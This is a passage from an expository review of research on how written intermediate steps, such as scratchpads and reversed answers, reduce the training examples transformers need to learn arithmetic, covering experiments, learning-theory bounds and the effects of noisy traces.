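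Subtraction was an exception for Davinci too, with the reverse and simplified formats both doing worse than plain. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 has already learned some arithmetic in the ordinary format and has to "unlearn" it before it can use a new one. A NanoGPT trained from scratch on 10,000 subtraction examples got 80.5% right with the plain format and 99.6% with the reverse format, so writing the answer backwards does not in itself make subtraction harder.

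Another experiment fits the same explanation. The researchers trained NanoGPT on three-digit sums in one format, then on four-digit sums in either the same format or a different one. Models learned fastest when the format stayed the same, and those that started with the detailed scratchpad had the most trouble switching. Nye and colleagues had likewise found that scratchpad training did not significantly help models that then had to answer directly.

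Unlearning doesn't explain the addition results, though. GPT-3's training data must also have contained far more sums with the answer in ordinary order than in reverse, yet the reverse format raised Davinci's accuracy from 34% to 80.9%. It is also unclear why Davinci learned plain subtraction so much better than plain addition from the same number of examples. Some of these differences may depend on the particular run, since each combination had only 1,000 examples and one set of results.

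### What the comparison leaves open

The longest numbers in these experiments had ten digits, and the main comparison stopped at three. The comparison used one small architecture, NanoGPT, with absolute position encoding. Some of the copying in the detailed scratchpad lines up the digits of each column, so a model that did this by other means might gain less from written steps. Lee and colleagues write that they do not know whether all their findings hold for the much larger models used in practice.

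Each format also differs from the previous one in several ways. Going from plain to reverse changes the order of the answer and adds dollar signs. The simplified scratchpad adds carries and labels, puts the final answer back in its ordinary order, and uses a longer training run. The detailed scratchpad adds the number lengths, the remaining digits, the column totals and the partial answer. Any of these additions, or several together, could explain the drop from 2,000 examples to 1,000.

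Some simple intermediate formats would have helped to separate the causes. One would write only the reversed answer, with the carry after each digit. Another would keep the detailed scratchpad but leave out the column totals, to test whether writing the 15 in 8 + 7 = 15 is what reduces the number of training examples needed. The researchers did run a few tests on the content of the steps, including one that replaced the steps with meaningless characters.

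## Why written steps can reduce the number of examples needed

A trace splits one hard calculation into many easy ones. Lee and colleagues conjecture that their scratchpad models needed fewer examples because this makes the function longer to write out but "easier-to-learn". Other researchers have proved more exact results, mostly about tasks simpler than addition, and a few short calculations show how much of each result applies to column addition.

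### Counting the cases

The formats differ in how much the model must consider when it writes one digit of the answer. The numbers below are for three-digit sums.

| Format | What the next answer digit can depend on | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (top digit) | All six digits of the question | 1,000,000 |
| Reverse | The column's two digits, the previous column's two digits and the previous answer digit | 20,000 |
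| Simplified or detailed scratchpad | The column's two digits and the written carry | 200 |

The reverse format has 20,000 cases because two columns of digits have 100 × 100 combinations, and for each combination the previous answer digit can have two values, depending on the carry into its column. With a scratchpad, the carry into the current column is already in the text, which leaves 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases.

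Finding how many random sums it takes for all 200 cases to appear is a version of the coupon-collector problem, in which someone buys random packets until they own every card in a set. A column produces a carry with probability 0.45 if it receives none and 0.55 if it receives one. The units column never receives a carry, so the tens column receives one with probability 0.45, and the hundreds column receives one with probability 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495. Each carry depends on the earlier columns only through the carry just before it, so the carries form a Markov chain. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (2008) uses this fact to connect addition with card shuffling.

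Cases with a carry are rarer. For example, 7 + 8 with a carry of 1 appears in the tens column of one random sum in 222 and in the hundreds column of one in 202, so about 0.945% of random sums contain it. On average, it takes about (ln 100 + 0.577) / 0.00945, or roughly 550, random sums for all 100 cases with a carry to appear, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. The 100 cases without a carry appear more than twice as often and will almost certainly have appeared by then.

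This is only an illustration, but a simple calculation supports it. After 550 sums, each carry case has about a 0.55% chance of not having appeared, so on average about half a case out of 100 is missing, and the chance that all have appeared is a little under 60%. That chance is about 41% with 500 sums and about 99% with 1,000. The detailed scratchpad model reached 100% accuracy with 1,000 examples but not with 500.

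The match is partly luck. The simplified scratchpad has the same 200 cases as the detailed one but needed up to twice as many examples, so the number of cases can't explain the difference between them. One possible reason is that the detailed trace puts the two digits and the carry side by side, as in 8+7+0, while a model writing the simplified trace has to find the two digits in the question, where their positions change with the lengths of the numbers.

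For the reverse format, the number of cases is also a poor predictor, but here it overestimates the examples needed. A learner that memorised the format's 20,000 cases one by one would need more than 200,000 random sums to see them all. The reverse model was close to perfect with 4,000, so it must have learned that most of those cases are copies of one another. The number of cases is a guide to how hard a format is, but a network that finds the pattern needs far fewer examples than one that memorises.

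There is some direct evidence that the number of examples needed depends on the number of distinct steps. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) describes transformers that learned artificial reasoning paths through a network of states, where each link between two states is one possible step. The number of training paths they needed grew in proportion to the number of links, even though there are vastly more paths than links. Some models learned over 95% of the paths after training on as few as one in a hundred billion. Rewriting the traces so that they contained more distinct links raised the number of examples needed, so the shared steps have to be visible in the text.

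### Completing the addition table

Lee and colleagues compare addition with matrix completion, using whole sums instead of columns of digits. About 1,500 known sums are enough to complete a table of 100 rows because the addition table has rank 2, so it is the sum of two very simple tables. One holds the row number in every cell and the other holds the column number. In matrix notation, M = N1ᵀ + 1Nᵀ, where N is the column of numbers to add and 1 is a column of ones.

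An n × n table of rank 2 has only 4n − 4 independent values, so a table with 100 rows has 10,000 cells but only 396 independent values. The number of known sums needed to complete the table therefore grows roughly in proportion to n, not n². Lee and colleagues confirmed this by running their gap-filling algorithm on tables with 20, 50, 100 and 500 rows.

The algorithm can't fill a row with no known entries, but the network succeeds with numbers missing from its training data, so it must be doing something else as well. Removing numbers sometimes raised the plain model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing numbers works like hiding parts of the pictures when training an image classifier, which discourages the classifier from relying too much on a few details.

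Their main comparison provides a further argument. If 1,500 known sums are enough for 100 rows and the number grows in proportion to the rows, three-digit addition should need about 15,000. The reverse model needed at most 4,000 to get close to perfect accuracy, and the detailed scratchpad model needed 1,000. In 1,000 random sums, about 37% of the numbers never occur as the first number and 37% never occur as the second, so completion could fill only about 40% of the table. Even if the algorithm treated 128+367 and 367+128 as the same entry, it could fill only about 75%.

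Matrix completion also leaves out written steps, because it represents each example only as a row, a column and a total. It may help explain why accuracy jumps suddenly, but not why the jump comes earlier when the training text includes these steps.

### Guarantees for answers and for traces

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues set up the most widely used learning-theory framework for studying written steps in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025). They represent a language model as a function f that takes the text so far and outputs the next token. Starting from a question and applying f T times produces a trace of T tokens, the last of which is the answer. The learner has to find f within a known class F of functions, given m random questions with either the answers alone or the full traces. In both cases, the learner is tested on whether it gets the final answer right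 on new questions from the same source.

The number of examples needed is the smallest m such that, for every source of questions and every f in F, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner answers at most a fraction ε of new questions wrongly. The results below are for tokens that are either 0 or 1. For larger sets of tokens, the last row has a related dimension in place of d and an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible tokens.

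| Class F | Answers alone | Full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, with \|F\| functions | (2/ε)(ln \|F\| + ln(1/δ)) | The same |
| VC dimension d | (T·d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε | (d·log T·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε |

The last row leaves out constant factors. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the length of the trace with answers alone, but grows only with the logarithm of that length with full traces.

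The proof counts the patterns that a class can produce on N texts. This number grows at most like N^d. A set of m traces gives the learner m·T ordinary examples of "after this text comes this token", all of the same function, so the logarithm of the number of patterns is about d·log(mT). When the traces are hidden, the text before the answer could be any of up to 2^T continuations of the question, so the learner has to allow for about m·2^T texts, and the logarithm is about d·(T + log m). Joshi and colleagues also show that the growth with T is sometimes unavoidable. For every d and T there is a class for which any learner with fewer than dT/2 answers has an error of at least 25% with probability at least 0.8.

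Later papers have tightened the bound for traces. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) showed in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that the log T factor can be removed, though their bound has an extra factor that can be exponentially large in d. They also found that with answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) then established the best possible rate for traces, which does not depend on the length. Its method is impractical because it builds an enormous graph for every new question.

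In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser reach the same rate for 0/1 tokens, (d + log(1/δ))/ε, by training several predictors on random resamples of the data and choosing each token by majority vote. A single predictor that fits all the training traces cannot always avoid the log T factor. An ordinary transformer is closer to this single predictor than to a majority vote of several.

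Lee and colleagues found that their scratchpad formats needed about as many examples for ten-digit sums as for shorter ones, which is consistent with the number of examples not depending on length. The same was true of the reverse format, even though it has no written steps. This may be because the theorems assume a one-token answer, while the answer to a sum has a digit for every column and, when written in reverse, already works as a short trace.

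The first row of the table shows the difficulty. The column rule is a lookup table with 200 entries, each holding one of 10 answer digits and one of 2 carries, so there are 20^200 possible column rules and ln |F| is about 599. To guarantee at most 10% of sums wrong with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 12,000 examples, with or without steps. That is more than ten times as many as the model needed to reach perfect accuracy with the detailed scratchpad.

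Finding the rule can still take much more computation from answers alone than from traces. With traces, a learner can copy the entries of the table directly. With only answers, it has to search for a table that fits all of them, and for some classes this search is extremely hard. Joshi and colleagues prove this for linear thresholds, where each new token is 1 if a weighted sum of the last d tokens is large enough and 0 otherwise. With traces, a learner can find suitable weights quickly by linear programming. Without them, no algorithm can learn the class in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) if certain simple circuits are hard to learn, as standard cryptographic assumptions imply. The researchers call this computational gap "perhaps the biggest advantage" of training on traces. They don't know whether traces reduce the number of examples needed for this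 class.

### How much a trace reveals

Bounds of this kind say little about how informative a particular trace is. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure that in *CoT Information*. Let h* be the true rule and h a wrong one. The information that tells them apart is

I(h*, h) = −ln P(h and h* give the same trace and the same answer),

where P is the probability over random questions. The information for an error level ε, written I(ε), is the smallest such value among all the rules in the class whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions. If the class H is finite and contains the true rule, then (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε) traces are enough to bring the error down to ε with probability 1 − δ.

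A wrong rule agrees with one random trace with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), and with m independent traces with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). Summing over the rules in H shows that the probability that any wrong rule agrees with all m traces is at most |H|·e^(−m·I(ε)). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula. Since I(ε) is never smaller than ε, a trace is at least as useful as an answer alone under these assumptions. It is no more useful if the steps have nothing to do with the answer. If every trace revealed the entire rule, one example would be enough.

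The researchers tested the measure on finite automata, small machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few states, and accept or reject the string. The trace was the list of states visited. For strings of ten symbols, the measure estimated that one trace was worth about 600 answers, and in simulations traces reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. Revealing more of the ten states raised the value of a trace, but each extra state added less than the one before. For short linear-threshold sequences, the measure predicted a sixfold reduction in examples, and the simulation showed a reduction of about fivefold.

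The same calculation gives a very different result for column addition. If a learner has the column rule right except for one entry, so that it writes 5 instead of 6 as the answer digit for 7 + 8 + 1, its trace and its answer are wrong on the same sums, a little under 1% of random ones. If only the carry in that entry is wrong, the next answer digit is off by one, so the mistake still shows up in the answer. By this measure, the trace of a sum is almost exactly as informative as its answer. The result differs from the one for automata because the answer to a sum contains evidence about every column, while an automaton only answers yes or no.

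That holds for a learner that considers only column rules. A transformer can also learn shortcuts, such as guessing a carry from one neighbouring column, and a trace may expose these more often than an answer alone does. But the result suggests that written steps help with addition mainly by making the rule easier for the training procedure to find, and only to a small extent by adding information.

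The guarantee fails when no rule in the class can reproduce the traces. Altabaa and colleagues give an example in which some rule fits all the answers but no rule fits any of the traces. A learner that tries to fit the traces then has no basis for choosing between rules, and would do better to ignore the traces.

### Short steps and long traces

Wies, Levine and Shashua prove a result about an actual training procedure in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022). They train a simple recurrent network by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights a little after each example. During training the network receives the correct earlier steps, and at test time it has to use its own. They assume that each token to be written depends on at most N earlier tokens, through the sign of a polynomial applied to a weighted sum. The network must also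 be wide enough, and training adjusts only its recurrent weights. The average error on the final answer is then below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after about

((φ + log(1/δ)) / ε)²

training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each step uses one example. The quantity φ grows polynomially with the length of the sequence but exponentially with N and with the degree of the polynomial. A long trace therefore costs relatively little, while a step that depends on many tokens is expensive.

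Column addition in binary fits this well. Each new digit and carry depends on three earlier tokens (the two digits in the column and the previous carry), so N stays at 3 however long the numbers are. The top digit of a plain answer can depend on every digit of the question, so the bound grows exponentially with the length of the numbers. Transformers do learn plain addition, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it.

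For a task called parity, Wies and colleagues also prove that learning fails without steps. The network receives d bits and must determine whether an unknown half of them contains an odd number of ones. The written steps give the parity of pairs of bits, then of groups of four, and so on. The number of updates needed grows polynomially with d when the steps are included, but exponentially without them for gradient descent on the full data. Training on random samples can avoid this exponential growth if the starting weights have a special design. Wies and colleagues also trained transformers on parity. At 32 bits, the transformer learned the task easily with the written steps but had learned nothing without them after two million training steps.

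In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) measures how many tokens the intermediate steps require by the length complexity of a class of functions. This is the smallest T such that, for every function in the class, some next-token predictor from a chosen class always gives the correct output as its T-th token. Linear predictors, which are among the simplest, cannot compute parity without intermediate tokens. With intermediate tokens, they can compute anything that a circuit of T threshold gates can, by writing one token per gate. For the parity of n bits, a number of tokens proportional to log n is enough.

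A shorter trace needs steps that are harder to learn. If each step can combine up to k bits, the length complexity of parity on n bits is proportional to n/k. For 64 bits, the trace takes 63 tokens if each step combines two bits and 9 if each combines eight. But the learner has to discover which bits to combine, and there are 2,016 possible pairs and more than four billion groups of eight. The time that gradient descent and similar methods need for this grows exponentially with k.

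The two scratchpads for addition differ in a similar way. The detailed one is longer, but writing out each column total makes its steps easier.

Malach's result assumes a separate predictor for each of the T steps, so the number of examples needed grows with the number of steps. Joshi and colleagues avoid this growth by using one function to generate every token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but with absolute position encoding it can still learn partly separate rules for different columns. The test with a digit missing from one column showed that NanoGPT shares much of what it learns between columns, but not everything.

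### Where the theory stops

None of these results predicts which of two correct traces a given transformer will learn from fewer examples. The simplified and detailed scratchpads describe the same column rule, but the detailed one is several times longer. A bound that depends on log T is therefore slightly lower for the simplified scratchpad, and the bounds without T are the same for both. In the experiment, however, the model needed half as many examples with the detailed scratchpad as with the simplified one.

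Results specific to transformers don't close this gap. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) derives an optimal rate for transformers that learn from traces, but the rate has to cover every source of questions and every rule that such a transformer could follow, and column addition is just one easy rule among them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a much better bound for parity with steps than without. It also notes that one earlier explanation, that functions depending on many inputs at once need written steps to be learned efficiently, is still a conjecture in its general form.

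Correct traces can differ a great deal in how easily a network learns from them. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned the parity of k bits out of 100 from traces that correctly combined the bits step by step. The number of examples needed for 95% accuracy barely changed with k when every trace used the same order, but grew almost in proportion to k when each trace used its own random order.

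The choice of network also affects the results. Malach trained a network with 775 million weights to multiply four-digit numbers using written steps. It had no attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions, and got 96.9% of the products exactly right. A transformer with 70 million weights, trained on the same written steps, got only 72% of the individual digits right. Malach thinks a larger transformer might do better with more computing power.

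The guarantees also apply only to new questions from the same source as the training data, so they do not cover longer sums. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to judge logical statements true or false, either directly or after writing out a proof. The training statements had short proofs, and the test statements had longer ones. Writing the proof helped on families of statements with many different statements and fairly short proofs. On a family with few distinct statements and very long proofs, the models that answered directly did better by as much as 50 percentage points, even though every training proof was correct.

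## Which steps are written, and whether they are correct

Two correct traces of about the same length can give very different results. For example, Lee and colleagues wrote two detailed scratchpads for subtracting numbers of up to three digits. Both state the lengths of the numbers and then work through the columns from the units upward, but they handle negative answers differently. The column-first trace subtracts every column as it stands and corrects the result at the end if it is negative. The comparison-first trace states which number is larger and, if it is the second, swaps the two and puts a minus sign in front of the answer.

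For 128−367 the two traces run as follows.

| Stage | Column-first trace | Comparison-first trace |
|---|---|---|
| Before the columns | (nothing) | `128<367 : 128-367=-(367-128)` |
| Units | 8−7−0 = 1, borrow 0 | 7−8−0+10 = 9, borrow −1 |
| Tens | 2−6−0+10 = 6, borrow −1 | 6−2−1 = 3, borrow 0 |
| Hundreds | 1−3−1 = −3, borrow −1 | 3−1−0 = 2, borrow 0 |
| Partial answer | −3, 6, 1 | 2, 3, 9 |
| Last step | −300+61 = −239 | Add the minus sign: −239 |

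The borrow is −1 when a column has to take ten from the column to its left. Lee and colleagues trained a NanoGPT on 10,000 examples of each kind. The comparison-first model was considerably less accurate, and most of its errors came from the comparison. It often picked the wrong number as the larger one and then carried out the column steps correctly.

### The hardest step in a trace

Each column step involves two digits and a borrow. Writing the "<" in 128<367, however, is a single choice that can depend on all six digits, much like the top digit of a plain sum. The column-first trace works out the same information one column at a time, because the borrow left after the hundreds column is −1 exactly when the first number is smaller. Its last step is harder than the others, since the model has to subtract 61 from 300 and write the hundreds digit first, but it depends on only three digits.

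A network of this size can learn to compare numbers if it gets enough suitable examples. Zhao and colleagues trained one to sort sets of four numbers with three or four digits each. Early in training it ordered numbers by their first digit, putting 2774 before 524, 996 and 875, for example. It made this mistake in up to 78% of the test cases designed to provoke it. The mistake became rarer with more training, and the final error rate on ordinary test cases was 1.7%. That took 100,000 examples, chosen to include many numbers that begin with the same digits. When the researchers drew the numbers at random instead, the model's accuracy at comparing last digits stayed at around 70%. The subtraction model had a tenth as many examples and had to learn both comparison and subtraction from them.

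Multiplication can also fail at one difficult step. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained small models on traces for all four operations. The multiplication trace splits both numbers by place value, multiplies every pair of parts and adds all the products in one line. In one printed example, 983×43, the model got all six products right but added them incorrectly, writing 36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9 = 43992 instead of 42269. Accuracy on 1,000 multiplication problems never exceeded 11.2%. Kasliwal suggests adding the products two at a time but did not test this.

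For division, Kasliwal did replace the difficult step. The original trace involved guessing large multiples of the divisor, and a model trained on it for 100,000 training steps solved one of 25 test problems. The new trace used long division, finding one digit of the answer at a time, and a model trained on it solved 14 of 25 after 30,000 training steps. The order of the training material also changed between the two runs, so the new trace may not account for all of the improvement. On a larger test, the new model solved 87% of 300 problems with a one-digit divisor but only 9% of 700 with a two-digit divisor, where finding each digit of the answer is harder.

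Breaking a calculation into steps therefore helps only if the steps are easier than the whole. Lee and colleagues make the same point about their traces for sines and square roots, in which each step involves taking a power or dividing and so may be no easier than the original problem.

### Random errors in the steps

Lee and colleagues also trained models on simplified scratchpads with errors. They replaced the answer digits, the carries or both in the intermediate steps with random values, but kept the final answer correct. In a trace for 128+367, the three columns might give the digits 2, 7 and 0, but the last line would still be 495. These models needed more examples than models trained on correct steps, but reached full accuracy when given enough.

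A model trained on random steps must get the answer from the question, because the steps contain nothing useful. When both the digits and the carries are random, this is close to the control that Nye and colleagues did not run in 2021, in which the trace is meaningless filler. Such a trace gives the model extra runs of the network before it answers, but no intermediate results to look up. The model learns more slowly with random steps, which suggests that correct steps help because of what they contain. It still succeeds eventually, so it can also learn to add without them.

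Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when a model stops using its steps. They trained small transformers on two million calculations with one written step, such as 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. They replaced numbers in the question and in the written step with random ones at various rates, but always gave the answer to the original question. To test whether a trained model used the step, they changed the 18 to another number and checked whether the answer changed.

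When the steps contained few errors, the model's answer followed the altered step. Above a critical error rate, changing the step hardly affected the answer, so the model was working directly from the question. That rate depended on how many errors the questions contained. Models kept using the step even when ignoring it would have made their predictions slightly better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since working out 18−19 takes one operation and starting again from the question takes two. Models given questions with three operations relied more on the step.

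These results fit the outcome for addition. The error rate of completely random steps is far above any such threshold, and the questions had no errors, so a model would learn to ignore the steps. But it then has to write the top digit of the answer first without any carries to look up, as in the plain format.

### Errors that spread

A random wrong digit in an otherwise correct trace is different from a mistake that affects later steps. Suppose the units total in 128+367 is written as 5 instead of 15. If the error is isolated, the carry is still 1 and the trace ends with 495. If the error spreads, the carry becomes 0, the tens digit becomes 8, and the trace ends with 485.

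Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared the two kinds, which they call static and dynamic noise. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million weights, on 20,000 sums of numbers with one to ten digits. Their trace is a list of variables, such as the two current digits, their total, the carry and the answer so far. The model trained on correct traces got every test sum right, even with 1,000 examples. A model trained on bare answers got 97.2% right, despite ten times as many passes through its data.

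Static noise consisted of random changes to digits in the finished traces. These changes could fall anywhere in the text the model had to write, but not in the questions.

| Corruption | Effect on addition |
|---|---|
| 70% of digits changed in every trace | Still perfect |
| 90% of digits changed in every trace | The model learned nothing |
| Digits changed in a share of the bare answers | Accuracy fell steadily to zero as the share rose to 100% |
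| 75% of lines deleted in every trace | About 60% |
| All intermediate lines deleted in every trace | About 91% |
| Spreading errors in every trace, at rates above 50% | The model learned nothing |

A model can learn from traces in which most digits are wrong, because random errors are spread evenly over the wrong digits. If each corrupted digit is always replaced by a different one, then with 70% corruption the correct digit appears 30% of the time and each of the nine wrong digits about 8% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies will still choose the correct digit. With 90% corruption, each of the ten digits appears 10% of the time, so the traces contain no information about which is correct. In tests at more closely spaced corruption levels, accuracy began to fall at about 75%, somewhat before that limit.

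This also explains why Lee and colleagues' models could learn from completely random steps while Havrilla and Iyer's could not. Lee and colleagues always gave the correct final answer, which their models could still learn from.

The correct digit was often still the most common one, so frequencies alone don't explain why models trained on bare answers did so much worse. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model with a trace can check several earlier steps and rely less on any one of them. They also suggest that a model trained on traces needs so few examples that a small amount of good data is enough. The models trained on bare answers may also have memorised more of the errors, because they saw each example 100 times.

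Missing lines did more harm than wrong digits. Training on traces with a random three quarters of their lines missing was worse than training without traces, probably because every example had a different form and the model could not predict which line should come next.

Spreading errors were worse still, and the model failed to learn the correct method even at low error rates. But the rates of the two kinds of noise aren't directly comparable, because a static rate applies to each digit, while a dynamic rate applies to each new number the program creates, and one dynamic error can spoil the rest of the trace. The traces create about seven numbers per column, or about 70 in a ten-digit sum, so at an error rate of 10%, fewer than one such trace in a thousand would be error-free. Errors can also make a trace much longer.

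Havrilla and Iyer recommend removing training examples with errors that spread to later steps and worrying less about isolated errors. They expect traces written by a larger model to contain mostly isolated errors. Smaller models may be less suitable for writing traces. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, partway through training, had learned the right procedure for a calculation but still made mistakes when adding small numbers. These mistakes carried through the later steps and made the final answer wrong.

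Random errors also did more harm in the multiplication and division traces than in the addition traces, which included every small calculation. To save space in the multiplication and division traces, Havrilla and Iyer left out the working for additions and subtractions, so the model had to do each of these in one step.

### Steps that leave the rule unclear

Correct steps can still leave the rule unclear. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) describe a trace in which 2 + 6 gives a carry of 0 and 8 + 7 gives a carry of 1. A reader who did not know column addition could conclude that two even digits never produce a carry, or that the first column never does. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote out the reasons for each step, a method they call algorithmic prompting.

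They put three solved sums, with answers of up to five digits, into the prompt of Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing program code, and then asked it a new question without training it further. The results therefore show which traces a trained model can imitate from a few examples, but not which are easiest to learn through training.

Zhou and colleagues tested two changes to their full prompt separately. One left out the equation that shows how to get the carry. The other made the model find the right digit in the whole number at each step, whereas in the full prompt the model copies the digits not yet added and always uses the last one. Removing either feature significantly lowered accuracy. With the full prompt, the model got 90.5% of sums with 19-digit answers right, compared with 9.5% for a prompt with only questions and answers.

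The scratchpad that Nye and colleagues designed for fine-tuning did extremely badly as a prompt. It did considerably better with added steps showing how each answer digit and carry is calculated, and also with commas instead of spaces between the digits. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the original format was strict enough to stop the model from using sums it had memorised, without showing the rule clearly enough for the model to learn it.

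The notes from MIT CSAIL report similar tests, also on Codex with three solved sums in the prompt. Accuracy fell when the prompt left out the digit to write and the carry for each column, and when it left out the reversed answer before the final answer. It also fell when the prompt did not mark which number in a sum such as 1+8+9 was the carry. Telling the model that it was "a perfect calculator" made little or no difference. Each test used only 100 sums per number length, so small differences between prompts may be due to chance.

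The notes also report that a scratchpad does not always help. On sums in their usual form, the model did as well with ordinary solved examples as with a scratchpad, or better. When the digits were separated by commas, ordinary examples failed and the scratchpad helped a great deal. The model had presumably seen many sums in the usual form during pretraining, but few with commas.

Explaining the carry should matter less in training than in a prompt, because a thousand training sums include nearly every combination of two digits and a carry, while three examples in a prompt fit many possible rules. Havrilla and Iyer's fine-tuning tests support this. They got the best results from a bare list of changing values, and adding program code or English explanations did not help and sometimes made results worse. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that English explanations clearly improved their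 prompts.

Copying the remaining digits helped in both settings. Havrilla and Iyer's best trace removes the last digit of each number after using it, so the model never has to count digits to find the right one. Their results also support an earlier guess that the detailed scratchpad helps GPT-3 partly by splitting long tokens into digits. On five-digit sums without spaces between the digits, Pythia got 25% right when trained on answers alone and 95% when trained with traces. With spaces, it got 94% and 100%.

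Putting wrong steps in a prompt can test whether the model follows the method or only copies its form. Zhou and colleagues changed a digit in the calculations in their solved examples. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps had errors, and to almost zero when every step did. The correct rule still fits the examples best when only a few steps are wrong, but the model learns a different rule from consistent errors. Earlier studies had found that wrong answers or wrong reasoning in a prompt did little harm, so a detailed method seems to make the model rely more on what the prompt contains. In Zhou and colleagues' study, when the final answer was right, every intermediate step was right too.

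Random errors in a prompt's examples also reduce accuracy more than random errors in training data. Havrilla and Iyer found that GPT-4 added ten-digit numbers with 92% accuracy when the prompt had six correct examples. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed random digits in more of the examples, and reached zero when all six had errors. Six examples are too few for the mistakes to average out, as they can over thousands of training examples.

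### Grouping digits by place

The detailed scratchpad added column totals and other details to the simplified one, so the 2023 comparison could not show how much the totals themselves helped. Zhao and colleagues came close to isolating their effect using sums of four three-digit numbers. They compared the plain format with a trace that groups the digits by place value and another that also writes each group's total.

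| Format | What follows 128+367+254+915= | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1664 | About 60,000 |
| Digits grouped | 100(1+3+2+9)+10(2+6+5+1)+1(8+7+4+5)=1664 | 10,000 |
| Digits grouped, with totals | 100(1+3+2+9)+10(2+6+5+1)+1(8+7+4+5) =100(15)+10(14)+1(24)=1664 | 1,000 |

Grouping the digits requires only copying, but it cut the number of training steps to a sixth. Writing the total of each group cut the number by a further factor of ten. The model still has to combine 15 hundreds, 14 tens and 24 units, but it no longer has to add twelve digits while writing the answer.

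The savings are smaller when measured in text. An example has about 21 characters in the plain format, 57 with grouped digits, and 78 with both grouped digits and totals. The grouped format therefore needed a little under half as much text as the plain format, and the format with totals needed about a sixteenth. Each training step used 512 examples, so the model trained with totals had processed about half a million examples, while the plain model had gone through its million examples about 30 times.

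These figures measure training time, not the number of different examples each format needs.

### The order in which the model learns the digits

With the digits grouped, the models learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, as they did in the plain format. With the totals, they also learned the thousands digit first, but learned the other three at almost the same time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written steps speed up learning but don't make models learn the digits in the order people use, from the units upward.

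Neither trace requires that order, though. Both put the hundreds group first, and neither includes the carries or works from the units upward. A trace like the detailed scratchpad would be a better test of whether written steps can change the learning order. Zhao and colleagues list carries as future work.

They attribute the order to correlations in the data that make the top digit the easiest to predict. They measure these correlations with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is above zero for the top digits and exactly zero between an input digit and the answer digit in the same column.

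Knowing one of the two digits in a column helps to predict the answer digit only when the carry out of that column is also known. For example, if one digit in the units column is 7 and the column produces no carry, the answer digit can only be 7, 8 or 9. If the carry is unknown, all ten digits are equally likely. A model that has learned something about the carry from the higher digits can then begin to learn the lower ones. In the experiments, the error on each digit fell when the model's predictions began to match these statistics.

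This also suggests why totals help so much. The first digit of the total 24 is the carry, and a larger value for any of the four units digits makes a larger total more likely. A model can therefore learn each column's total without first learning the columns to its left. That would explain why the three lower digits of the answer improved together, although Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

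The order stayed the same when the researchers reversed the digits of the input numbers, wrote the answer's digits in other sequences, used sums of two numbers, or increased the network to 100 million weights. It also appeared when they fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a model already trained on text. With the reverse format and two newer position encodings, the model had not learned the units digit after two million training steps.

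Several differences from the 2023 study may explain why the reverse format took more training than the plain format here.

| | Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Two numbers of up to three digits | Four numbers of up to three digits |
| Training sums | Up to 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Selection | Balanced by length and carries | Uniformly random |
| Presentation | Passages cut from one long text | One sum at a time, padded to a fixed length |
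| What they varied | Number of examples | Number of training steps |

How the sums were presented probably matters least, since Zhao and colleagues saw the same learning order with randomly cut passages too. The size of the units column may matter more. With two numbers, the units digit of the answer depends on two digits, which have 100 combinations. Lee and colleagues' balanced data always included all 100 one-digit sums, so the model could see every combination without higher digits. With four numbers there are 10,000 combinations, and uniformly random data contains almost no one-digit sums. In the reverse format, the model must write the units digit first, without help from the higher digits.

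The large training set also removes much of the reverse format's advantage, which is greatest when examples are scarce. A million sums are enough for the plain model to learn its harder rule. No experiment varied all these conditions together, so it is unclear which matters most.

A model can become accurate despite the unusual learning order. Zhao and colleagues tested reverse-format models on sums with the largest possible carry in every column, which are rare in random data. The model that added two numbers got 99.99% right, and the model that added four got 95.17%. On sums close to a multiple of 1,000, accuracy was between 95% and 98%, depending on how many numbers were added. So the models had learned a method that handles most, but not all, difficult cases.

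### Whether pretraining on text is necessary

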